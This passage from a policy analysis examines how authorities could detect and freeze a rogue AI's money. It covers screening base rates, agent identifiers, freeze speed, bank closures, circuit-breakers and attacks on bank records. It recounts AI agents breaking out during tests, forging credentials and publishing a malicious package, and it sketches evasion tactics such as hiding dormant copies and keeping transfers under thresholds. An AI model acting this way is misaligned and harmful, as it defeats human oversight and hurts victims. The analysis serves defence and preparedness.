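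All four groups argued over who the attacker was, because the responses they preferred for each possible attacker were incompatible. If China had launched the attack, participants would consider it an act of war and prepare for Chinese military action elsewhere, such as around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they would want a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they would want to work closely with China to lock down networks before the AI could spread.

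Participants weren't sure who was responsible, so they looked for steps that would make sense in any case, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised. They also asked for better ways to trace an AI agent to its origin or owner, and to tell an accident from a deliberate attack. Many thought the government would need help from AI companies, because most of the experts work there.

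The exercise shows how much a decision can depend on attribution, but it did not test whether investigators could provide it, because the organisers told the participants the answer after an imaginary week. Hugging Face and OpenAI took more than a week after the break-in to make the match, even though both had good logs and no government was trying to hide its involvement. None of the capabilities that Smith and colleagues list involves freezing the attacker's money.

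### Why screening every account would mostly flag innocent people

Searching all accounts for signs of an AI would mostly flag accounts controlled by people, even with a good test, because AI-controlled accounts would be so rare. Investigators might try such a search if they had no victim or suspicious payment to start from.

In an invented example, rogue AI systems control 5,000 of 500 million accounts. A test catches 90 percent of the AI-controlled accounts and wrongly flags only 0.1 percent of the rest.

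| | AI-controlled | Other accounts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 4,500 | 499,995 | 504,495 |
| Not flagged | 500 | 499,495,005 | 499,495,505 |
| **Total** | **5,000** | **499,995,000** | **500,000,000** |

The test finds 4,500 of the 5,000 accounts, but it also flags about 500,000 innocent ones. Fewer than 1 in 100 of its flags are right:

**4,500 ÷ 504,495 = 0.9%**

For half of the flags to be right, the test could flag no more than 4,500 innocent accounts. That is a false-alarm rate of 4,500 ÷ 499,995,000, or about 9 in a million, roughly 110 times lower than in the example. Catching more of the AI's accounts would hardly help. Even if the test found all 5,000, only about 1 percent of its flags would be right at the example's false-alarm rate.

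If a bank froze every flagged account, half a million people could lose access to their money. Checking each account first, at an hour each, would take more than 500,000 hours, or a year's work for about 280 people.

The same test works much better once investigators have a lead. Suppose 2,000 accounts received money from a hacked exchange and an AI controls 200 of them. The test would correctly flag 180 and wrongly flag about two, so 99 percent of its flags would be right. Investigators should therefore start from a theft, a suspicious server or a known nominee, and use the test to narrow down the accounts connected to it.

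A second test could also help, but only if it made different errors from the first. If it had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first test's, running it on the flagged accounts would leave 4,050 AI-controlled accounts and about 500 innocent ones. In practice, a small business's automatic payments might cause both tests to flag it wrongly.

Anthropic's search for break-ins worked in a similar way. After finding the fourth, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access. The scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. Claude found the same four break-ins, which involved seven test runs, and no others as serious. The search was practical because an AI could read each flagged transcript in full, including the agent's reasoning. A bank has no comparable record of why a customer made a payment.

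Customers' own AI agents would make the problem worse. Suppose 1 percent of customers, or 5 million people, let an agent use their accounts. A test that detected software perfectly would flag all 5 million as well as the 5,000 rogue accounts, so only about 1 in 1,000 flagged accounts would be rogue. Investigators would still need another way to find out whose software was operating each account.

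### Identifiers for AI agents

*Law at the Speed of AI* proposes a registry that would give each legitimate agent an identifier linking it to a responsible person or company. Arnold recommends that international organisations develop "know-your-API" standards for AI agents that use financial systems (an API lets one program use another).

Identifiers would make searches more accurate because investigators could set aside any agent that had one. In the example with 5 million authorised agents, a perfect test for software would then leave only the 5,000 rogue accounts. An identifier would also help if a registered agent began to misbehave, because the bank would know whom to call.

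As with the registry, identifiers would hinder a rogue AI only if services turned away agents without one. To do that, a bank would have to recognise that a customer was an AI, so banks would have to get better at checking people as well as agents. Ordinary checks can fall far short, as they did at the 309 companies that hired North Koreans.

An AI could also steal an identifier. OpenAI's agents found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and shared them with one another. They also forged administrator credentials that OpenAI's software accepted. Identifiers would be harder to misuse if they expired quickly and worked only on a particular machine, though an AI that had taken over that machine might still be able to use them.

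Refusing service can slow an AI down, as one of Anthropic's break-ins shows. During a test, a model called Claude Mythos 5 set out to publish a malicious software package on PyPI, a public registry for Python software. It needed an email address to open an account there, and the email services it tried required a phone number. It could not find a free number, so it tried to buy one with other people's payment credentials and looked for cryptocurrency to pay with, but neither attempt worked.

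After several services had kept it out, the model found a free email provider that did not ask for a phone number and that PyPI had not blocked. It opened the account and published the package, which 15 real computer systems downloaded and ran before PyPI removed it about an hour later.

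## How fast a freeze must be, and what can be done before the owner is known

If a rogue AI moved half of its remaining money out of reach every day, a freeze that took four days, like the one on Russia's reserves, would catch about 6 percent of it. If identifying the owner took another ten days, almost nothing would be left. In fraud cases, banks and police already avoid some of this delay by stopping a suspicious payment first and looking for the thief afterwards. Governments have also halted payments for everybody, which doesn't require knowing who owns the money but hurts many innocent people.

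### The race against transfers

The time a freeze takes is the sum of four delays:

**Total delay = detection + attribution + decision + execution**

Before a freeze takes effect, someone has to notice the danger (detection) and investigators have to connect the money to its owner (attribution). Governments then have to agree on an order, and custodians have to carry it out.

In Russia's case, detection and attribution took no time, because everyone could see the invasion and the reserves were in the central bank's own name. Nearly all of the four days went to 72 hours of diplomacy and a weekend of legal drafting. With a rogue AI, detection and attribution could be the slowest steps. The Hugging Face break-in took nine days to trace, even though nobody was trying to hide large sums of money.

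Suppose the owner moves a fixed fraction, f, of the remaining money out of reach each day. After t days:

**Share left = (1 − f)^t**

This gives a value for s, the share not yet moved, in the earlier formula for the share frozen. The daily rates in the table are invented.

| Share moved each day | Left after 1 day | Left after 4 days | Left after 14 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 98% | 92% | 75% |
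| 10% | 90% | 66% | 23% |
| 50% | 50% | 6% | 0.006% |

At the fastest rate, a 14-day delay leaves $61 of every $1 million.

Because the delays add up, a day saved through quicker detection helps as much as a day saved by holding fewer meetings. If 50 percent of the remaining money moves out of reach each day, acting a day sooner doubles the amount caught. At 2 percent a day, investigators can take an extra week to check that they have the right owner and lose only about 13 percent of the money.

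The formula leaves out the limits that banks and markets put on large transfers. If an AI has $10 million in one account and the bank lets it send $500,000 a day, $3 million will still be there after 14 days. With $100 million in the account, $93 million would remain. But an AI with 20 accounts of $500,000 each could empty them all in a day. Selling a lot of cryptocurrency quickly also pushes down the price, so an owner who wants full value has to sell slowly.

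The rate can also change suddenly. An AI that did not know about an investigation might leave its money alone for months, then move all of it within a minute of hearing about a freeze. The government would then lose very little by taking days to prepare before the announcement, but any gap between the announcement and the legal order could give the AI time to move all the money.

Even after money has moved, investigators may be able to trace some of it to the next account and freeze it there.

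### How fast authorities act in practice

Governments can be slow even when they know the target and the company that has to act is ready. The EU banned seven Russian banks from Swift on 2 March 2022. In a timeline on the news site Rappler, one source said the only open question was whether Swift had "five days or five minutes" to act. The ban took 10 to 12 days to carry out. Staff at Swift's headquarters had prepared for the decision, so the delay was probably meant to let other banks finish their business with the seven. An owner moving 2 percent of its remaining assets each day would have about 80 percent left after 11 days, and 0.05 percent if it moved 50 percent a day.

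Fraud cases better show what can be done quickly. When a victim reports a fraudulent transfer, an FBI unit called the Recovery Asset Team sends the details to a contact at the receiving bank and asks the bank to freeze the account. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026), the annual report of its Internet Crime Complaint Center, counts 3,900 such cases in 2025. The FBI's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process* gives separate figures for transfers within the United States. The attempted theft in the international row below is the total from the first report minus the domestic figure from the second.

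| Transfers in 2025 | Cases | Attempted theft | Frozen | Share frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within the US | 3,574 | $833 million | $507 million | 61% |
| To other countries | 326 | $331 million | $172 million | 52% |
| **Total** | **3,900** | **$1,164 million** | **$679 million** | **58%** |

The lower share abroad makes sense because a request to a foreign bank passes through more offices. The foreign cases were also larger, at about $1 million each compared with $233,000 at home.

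These results allow a rough check on the invented rates. If the banks typically acted three days after the theft, saving 58 percent would mean the thieves moved about 17 percent of the remaining money each day. At that rate, a 14-day delay would leave 8 percent. If the banks typically acted after one day, the thieves moved 42 percent a day, and a 14-day delay would leave almost nothing. The 58 percent is an average, though, and the banks may have caught all the money in some cases and none in others.

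The team's cases are probably easier than most, since the team can help only if somebody notices the theft and reports it in time. In 2025 Americans reported losing more than $2.9 billion to fake call centres alone, far more than the total in all the team's cases. When the victims were 60 or older, the share the team froze fell to 50 percent.

Thieves also make the team's work harder. The FBI warns that a thief who takes over a bank account may send 50 or more payments at once to different accounts at several banks. If the team learns that the money has moved on to a second bank, it asks that bank for a freeze too. A program could add many more transfers, so that each bank received the request after the money had left.

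For transfers abroad, the team works with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the US Treasury's financial intelligence unit. FinCEN (2026) reports that its rapid response programme has helped stop $1.8 billion since 2015 and recover more than $1 billion for victims. The programme is most likely to succeed if the victim reports a transfer within 72 hours.

To start the process, a victim has to give the name and number of the receiving account, the bank, the date and the amount. Nobody has to show who really controls the account, so an AI could not protect stolen money by putting it in a nominee's name. But the process needs a victim who has noticed the theft. Two of the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into had not noticed the break-ins, and money that an AI earned honestly would have no victim.

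### Stopping a payment on suspicion

A bank or an official can sometimes stop a payment before any victim complains. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, has tried to make this power more common. It revised its asset recovery standards in October 2023 (FATF, *Asset Recovery Guidance and Best Practices*, 2025). According to the Australian law firm Nyman Gibson Miralis (2025), countries must now be able to suspend suspicious transactions, whether attempted or under way. FATF also requires countries to have a way to confiscate property without a conviction, which could be useful against an AI that nobody can prosecute.

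The Basel Institute on Governance (2025) describes two common methods. A country's financial intelligence unit can order a temporary suspension, or it can withhold its consent to a payment that a bank has reported. In Britain, which uses the second method, a bank that suspects a payment involves the proceeds of crime can report it and ask the National Crime Agency for consent to go ahead. The agency has seven working days to refuse. If it refuses, the bank generally can't make the payment for another 31 days, and a court can extend that period.

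Together the two periods last about 40 days, more than four times as long as it took to trace the Hugging Face break-in. Investigators still have to find out who controls the money, but the owner can't move it while they look, so the time spent on attribution no longer counts towards the delay in the formula. If an AI was moving 10 percent of its remaining money each day and attribution took ten of the 14 days, suspending payments first would save 66 percent of the money instead of 23 percent.

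Suspension also suits a crisis in which the attacker is unknown. Officials in the RAND exercise run by Smith and colleagues looked for steps that would make sense whether China, terrorists or a rogue AI was responsible. Holding a suspicious payment for a week would make sense in all three cases, and if the suspicion is wrong, the customer gets the money back without challenging a sanctions listing.

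Somebody has to become suspicious before the payment goes through, which is hard because instant payment systems complete a transfer in seconds and a patient AI could keep its payments small and ordinary. Many countries also use their powers badly. FATF (2025) rates more than 80 percent of jurisdictions as having low or moderate effectiveness in recovering assets, and an AI could choose to bank in one of them.

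### Closing the banks

If officials know that dangerous transfers are taking place but can't tell which ones, they could stop all transfers of a certain type. Governments have done this before, though to stop panics rather than to catch thieves.

The largest American example came in March 1933. After weeks of bank runs, most states had closed their banks or limited withdrawals. President Franklin Roosevelt took office on Saturday 4 March, and at 1 a.m. on Monday he ordered every bank in the country to close. The closure also stopped people from withdrawing gold or sending it abroad. Banks began to reopen on 13 March, a week later, once officials judged them sound.

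During that week people lived on the cash they had, on credit from shops and on makeshift local money. The Treasury soon let banks make payments for food, medicine and wages. About 2,000 banks never reopened, but many of them would have failed anyway. The closure ended the panic, and within two weeks of the reopening people had put back more than half the cash they had withdrawn.

Roosevelt relied on the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917, IEEPA's predecessor. Congress then passed the Emergency Banking Act, part of which still lets a president restrict the business of banks in the Federal Reserve System during an emergency. That power does not require a foreign owner or a named target. It could therefore apply to a wholly domestic AI, which IEEPA would not cover, but it would also apply to everyone else with a bank account.

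Cyprus closed its banks on 16 March 2013 while it negotiated a rescue with the EU and the International Monetary Fund. They stayed shut for 12 days. Cash machines kept working, with limits on withdrawals, but businesses struggled to pay suppliers. When the banks reopened, customers could take out no more than €300 a day, and the government limited transfers abroad. The last of these controls ended in April 2015.

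While the banks in Cyprus were shut, the London operations of the two largest stayed open, as did a bank that one of them owned in Russia. Depositors who could use these had a way to get money out. A rogue AI with accounts in several countries would have the same advantage over ordinary customers, who usually have accounts in only one.

### Market circuit-breakers

A circuit-breaker is a rule that automatically halts trading when prices fall too far. In the United States, trading in shares stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7 percent in a day, and again if the fall reaches 13 percent. At 20 percent it stops for the rest of the day. The 7 percent rule halted the market four times in March 2020.

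These halts do far less harm than closing the banks because they are short and people can still buy food and pay their rent. They are also less effective at stopping money from moving. An AI could not sell its shares during a halt, but it could still send money from its bank account.

China found that a publicly known trigger can make matters worse. In January 2016 it introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5 percent fall and closed the market for the day after a 7 percent fall. The rule closed the market on two of its first four days, partly because investors hurried to sell before they were locked in, and the authorities suspended it. A rule that halted bank withdrawals once they passed a certain level could likewise make customers hurry to take their money out. An AI that knew the level could keep its own withdrawals just below it, or exceed it on purpose to cause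 disruption.

A few blockchains can be halted too. In October 2022 a thief created about $570 million worth of coins on BNB Smart Chain, a network linked to the exchange Binance. The companies and individuals who ran the network agreed to stop it for several hours. Most of the coins were still on the network, but about $100 million worth had already gone to other blockchains. Only a few dozen operators had to agree. Stopping Bitcoin would be far harder because it has thousands of operators around the world.

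### When a halt is worth its cost

Gruetzemacher proposes using drastic measures against a rogue AI once the damage is about as large as the damage the measures themselves would do. Officials deciding whether to halt payments would also have to allow for the chance that they were wrong about the threat.

Suppose that closing a country's banks costs $5 billion a day and that officials see a 20 percent chance that a rogue AI is really moving money. A one-day closure is then worth it only if it would prevent more than $25 billion of harm:

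**$5 billion ÷ 0.2 = $25 billion**

If the closure would prevent only half the harm, because the AI kept the rest of its money in cryptocurrency, the figure rises to $50 billion. These sums are invented, but no plausible estimate would justify closing the banks to stop an AI from moving $10 million. The closure would make sense only if the AI was about to buy something terrible with the money or was attacking the banks themselves.

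Narrower halts could be justified by much less harm. Banks could hold large payments to new recipients for a day, or exchanges could delay withdrawals. If such a measure cost $50 million a day, the same 20 percent chance would justify it if the harm at stake were $250 million. Limits like Cyprus's €300 a day would let people buy food while making it slow to move a fortune. They would be weakest against an AI with many nominees, since 1,000 accounts could still pay out €300,000 a day.

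Officials would probably accept a halt more readily if it was short, exempted essentials and began when banks were already closed. A weekend closure would cost very little, but it would not stop cryptocurrency transfers.

### What the response plans say about money

Plans for responding to a loss of control focus on machines. Gruetzemacher wants responders to target five "survival dependencies," and finance is not one of them. Finance comes up mainly as something AI systems might damage. In one example, many AI systems compete for resources so quickly that they use up energy or "financial liquidity" before people can intervene.

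Gruetzemacher also distinguishes accidents from deliberate resistance. If several AI systems are interacting dangerously by accident, automatic circuit-breakers can separate them and then reset. If an AI is working against its controllers, officials should escalate step by step and keep each measure in place until they have verified that the AI is no longer a threat. A bank closure fits the first approach, while an asset freeze fits the second because it can last for years.

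Drastic technical measures have attracted more study than financial ones. The RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers three that the United States might take alone. One is to set off nuclear weapons high above the Earth so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics. Strongly affecting a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 detonations, and other nuclear powers could mistake them for an attack. Another is to shut down the internet, for instance by disabling the servers that translate website names into numerical addresses. Nine of the 12 organisations that run the main servers are based in the United States. Most lookups would fail after about a day, but an AI could use the numerical addresses directly.

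The last option is to release other AI tools to hunt the rogue AI or compete with it for computing power. Vermeer concludes that none of the three options is likely to be reliable.

The paper sets aside "nontechnical" options, such as deterring or coercing an AI, though Vermeer thinks they are probably critical to an overall strategy. An asset freeze would presumably be one of these options. Vermeer lists financial systems among the things an internet shutdown would disrupt. If officials planned both a shutdown and a freeze, the freeze would have to come first, because banks and exchanges would need the network to receive the freeze order and carry it out.

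Somani and colleagues find that AI companies' safety plans have no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. They recommend that governments share more information with developers and others, including by tracking computing resources. It would make sense to track large payments for computing power too.

In *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) focus on limiting what an AI can access before anything goes wrong. They advise developers to remove any "affordances" (the resources and opportunities available to a system) that a task does not require. Access to money would be one. A coding agent that never has to buy anything does not need a wallet, and without one it has no money to freeze. They also call for emergency response plans that are "wide-reaching" and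 "easy-to-enact".

China's approach also puts prevention first. Its emergency law divides the work into four phases: preparing for a disaster, watching for warning signs, responding, and rebuilding afterwards. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) deal mostly with the first two in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, an expanded version of *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*. They compare their proposals to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes, whereas a freeze would belong to the response phase.

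The table also compares how soon AI developers elsewhere have to report an incident. It shows how much money an AI would have left at each deadline if it moved half of what remained every day.

| Rule | Deadline | Share left |
|---|---|---|
| California, imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 50% |
| EU code of practice, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 25% |
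| New York, safety incidents | 72 hours | 12.5% |
| EU code of practice, serious cybersecurity breaches | 5 days | 3% |

A developer can report before the deadline, and a good one would. But legislators designed these deadlines to protect public safety, not to stop fast-moving money. Someone would still have to warn the banks and exchanges after the report arrived.

That warning would travel faster if regulators had agreed on a procedure beforehand. Chatham House, a British think tank, suggests that the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from major economies, could extend its crisis arrangements to financial shocks caused by AI. The Board could do this without waiting for governments to negotiate a treaty.

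### Computing power first, or money as well?

There is a good case for cutting off an AI's computing power before trying to freeze its money. An AI that steals what it needs can run without money, but not without computers. Shutting it down also stops it from sending payments, while a freeze catches only what is left when the order arrives. The money may also be impossible to freeze if the AI keeps it in self-custody.

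This reasoning works best when responders can reach every copy at once. Gruetzemacher describes a short period after an escape when a capable AI has not yet spread and still depends on computers that people can identify. Responders who found it during that period would have little reason to wait for a freeze.

If responders missed some copies, money would matter much more. In the earlier example, an AI has $1 million in savings and 100 copies, each costing $1,000 a month to run. If responders shut down 90 copies, the other ten could use the savings to rent replacements for all 90 and keep them running for 11 months. If a freeze had caught 80 percent of the savings, the money would last only about two months. This assumes that the AI has to pay for its computing power and can find a seller, which researchers dispute.

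Cutting off only the computers would warn the AI's surviving copies to move their money, while freezing only the money would warn all the copies, which could then copy themselves to new machines. Officials should try to do both at once, after preparing in secret, much as the coalition did before markets opened in 2022. If they can't coordinate the two, they should usually shut down the computers first, because an AI with money but no computers can do very little beyond any payments it has already automated.

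Investigators should copy what is on the machines before anyone wipes them. The files might contain account details, the names of nominees or the secret keys to cryptocurrency. If someone wiped the only copy of a key, neither the AI nor the people it had stolen the coins from could move them.

Even a successful shutdown might not be final. Gruetzemacher warns that an AI could hide dormant copies on home devices and program them to restart once officials relaxed their controls. A restarted copy with no money would be a smaller problem than one that could still use its old accounts, so a freeze should stay in place after the shutdown.

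### Attacks on custodians' records

A freeze depends on the custodian's records being accurate. An AI that could break into a bank might remove the flag that blocks its account, change the owner's name or destroy the records. This kind of intrusion is plausible, since OpenAI's agents used forged administrator credentials during the July 2026 attack.

The danger received little attention in the debate over Russia's reserves, although Russia has skilled hackers. One reason may be that Russia had little to gain from attacking the records. Its central bank is suing Euroclear for the money and needs accurate records to prove what Euroclear owes. A rogue AI with no legal claim would not have that reason to leave the records alone.

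In February 2016, hackers broke into the computers of Bangladesh's central bank and sent orders over Swift to move $951 million out of its account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. The New York Fed did not carry out most of the orders, but $81 million reached accounts in the Philippines, and most of it disappeared. The hackers struck at the start of the Bangladeshi weekend, when few people were at work to notice. Their software deleted records of the transfers and interfered with a printer that would have alerted staff. American prosecutors later blamed North Korea.

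The hackers tampered with records at one bank, but they could not change the matching records in New York. Most large holdings have the same protection. If someone altered Euroclear's record of a deposit at a Canadian bank, the two companies' books would no longer agree, and staff would look for the reason. To avoid this, an AI would have to change both sets of records in the same way and at about the same time. The mark that blocks an account would be easier to change, because there might be no copy of it at another company.

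To protect against ransomware, which locks up a victim's data until the victim pays, the FBI recommends keeping backups offline in a form that nobody can alter. Such backups would also help a bank recover from an AI's attack, but they would be less useful if the AI had been making small changes for months, since the older copies would contain some of the false entries too. Banks could also require two employees to approve the release of any frozen account, with one of them checking a list kept offline.

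Banks use cryptography to check that an instruction is genuine, so an AI that could break it might be able to forge one without stealing a password. In the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026), the two companies said their unreleased models had separately found mathematical flaws in some of the cryptography that secures the internet. They said the flaws posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American post-quantum standards.

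An AI might do more damage by making a bank's records unreliable than by stealing from the bank. A bank that could not trust its own balances would have to stop payments until it had restored them, so the AI could force the kind of closure officials had been trying to avoid. It could also threaten to do this if anyone froze its money. Before ordering a freeze, officials would then need to know how quickly banks could restore their records.
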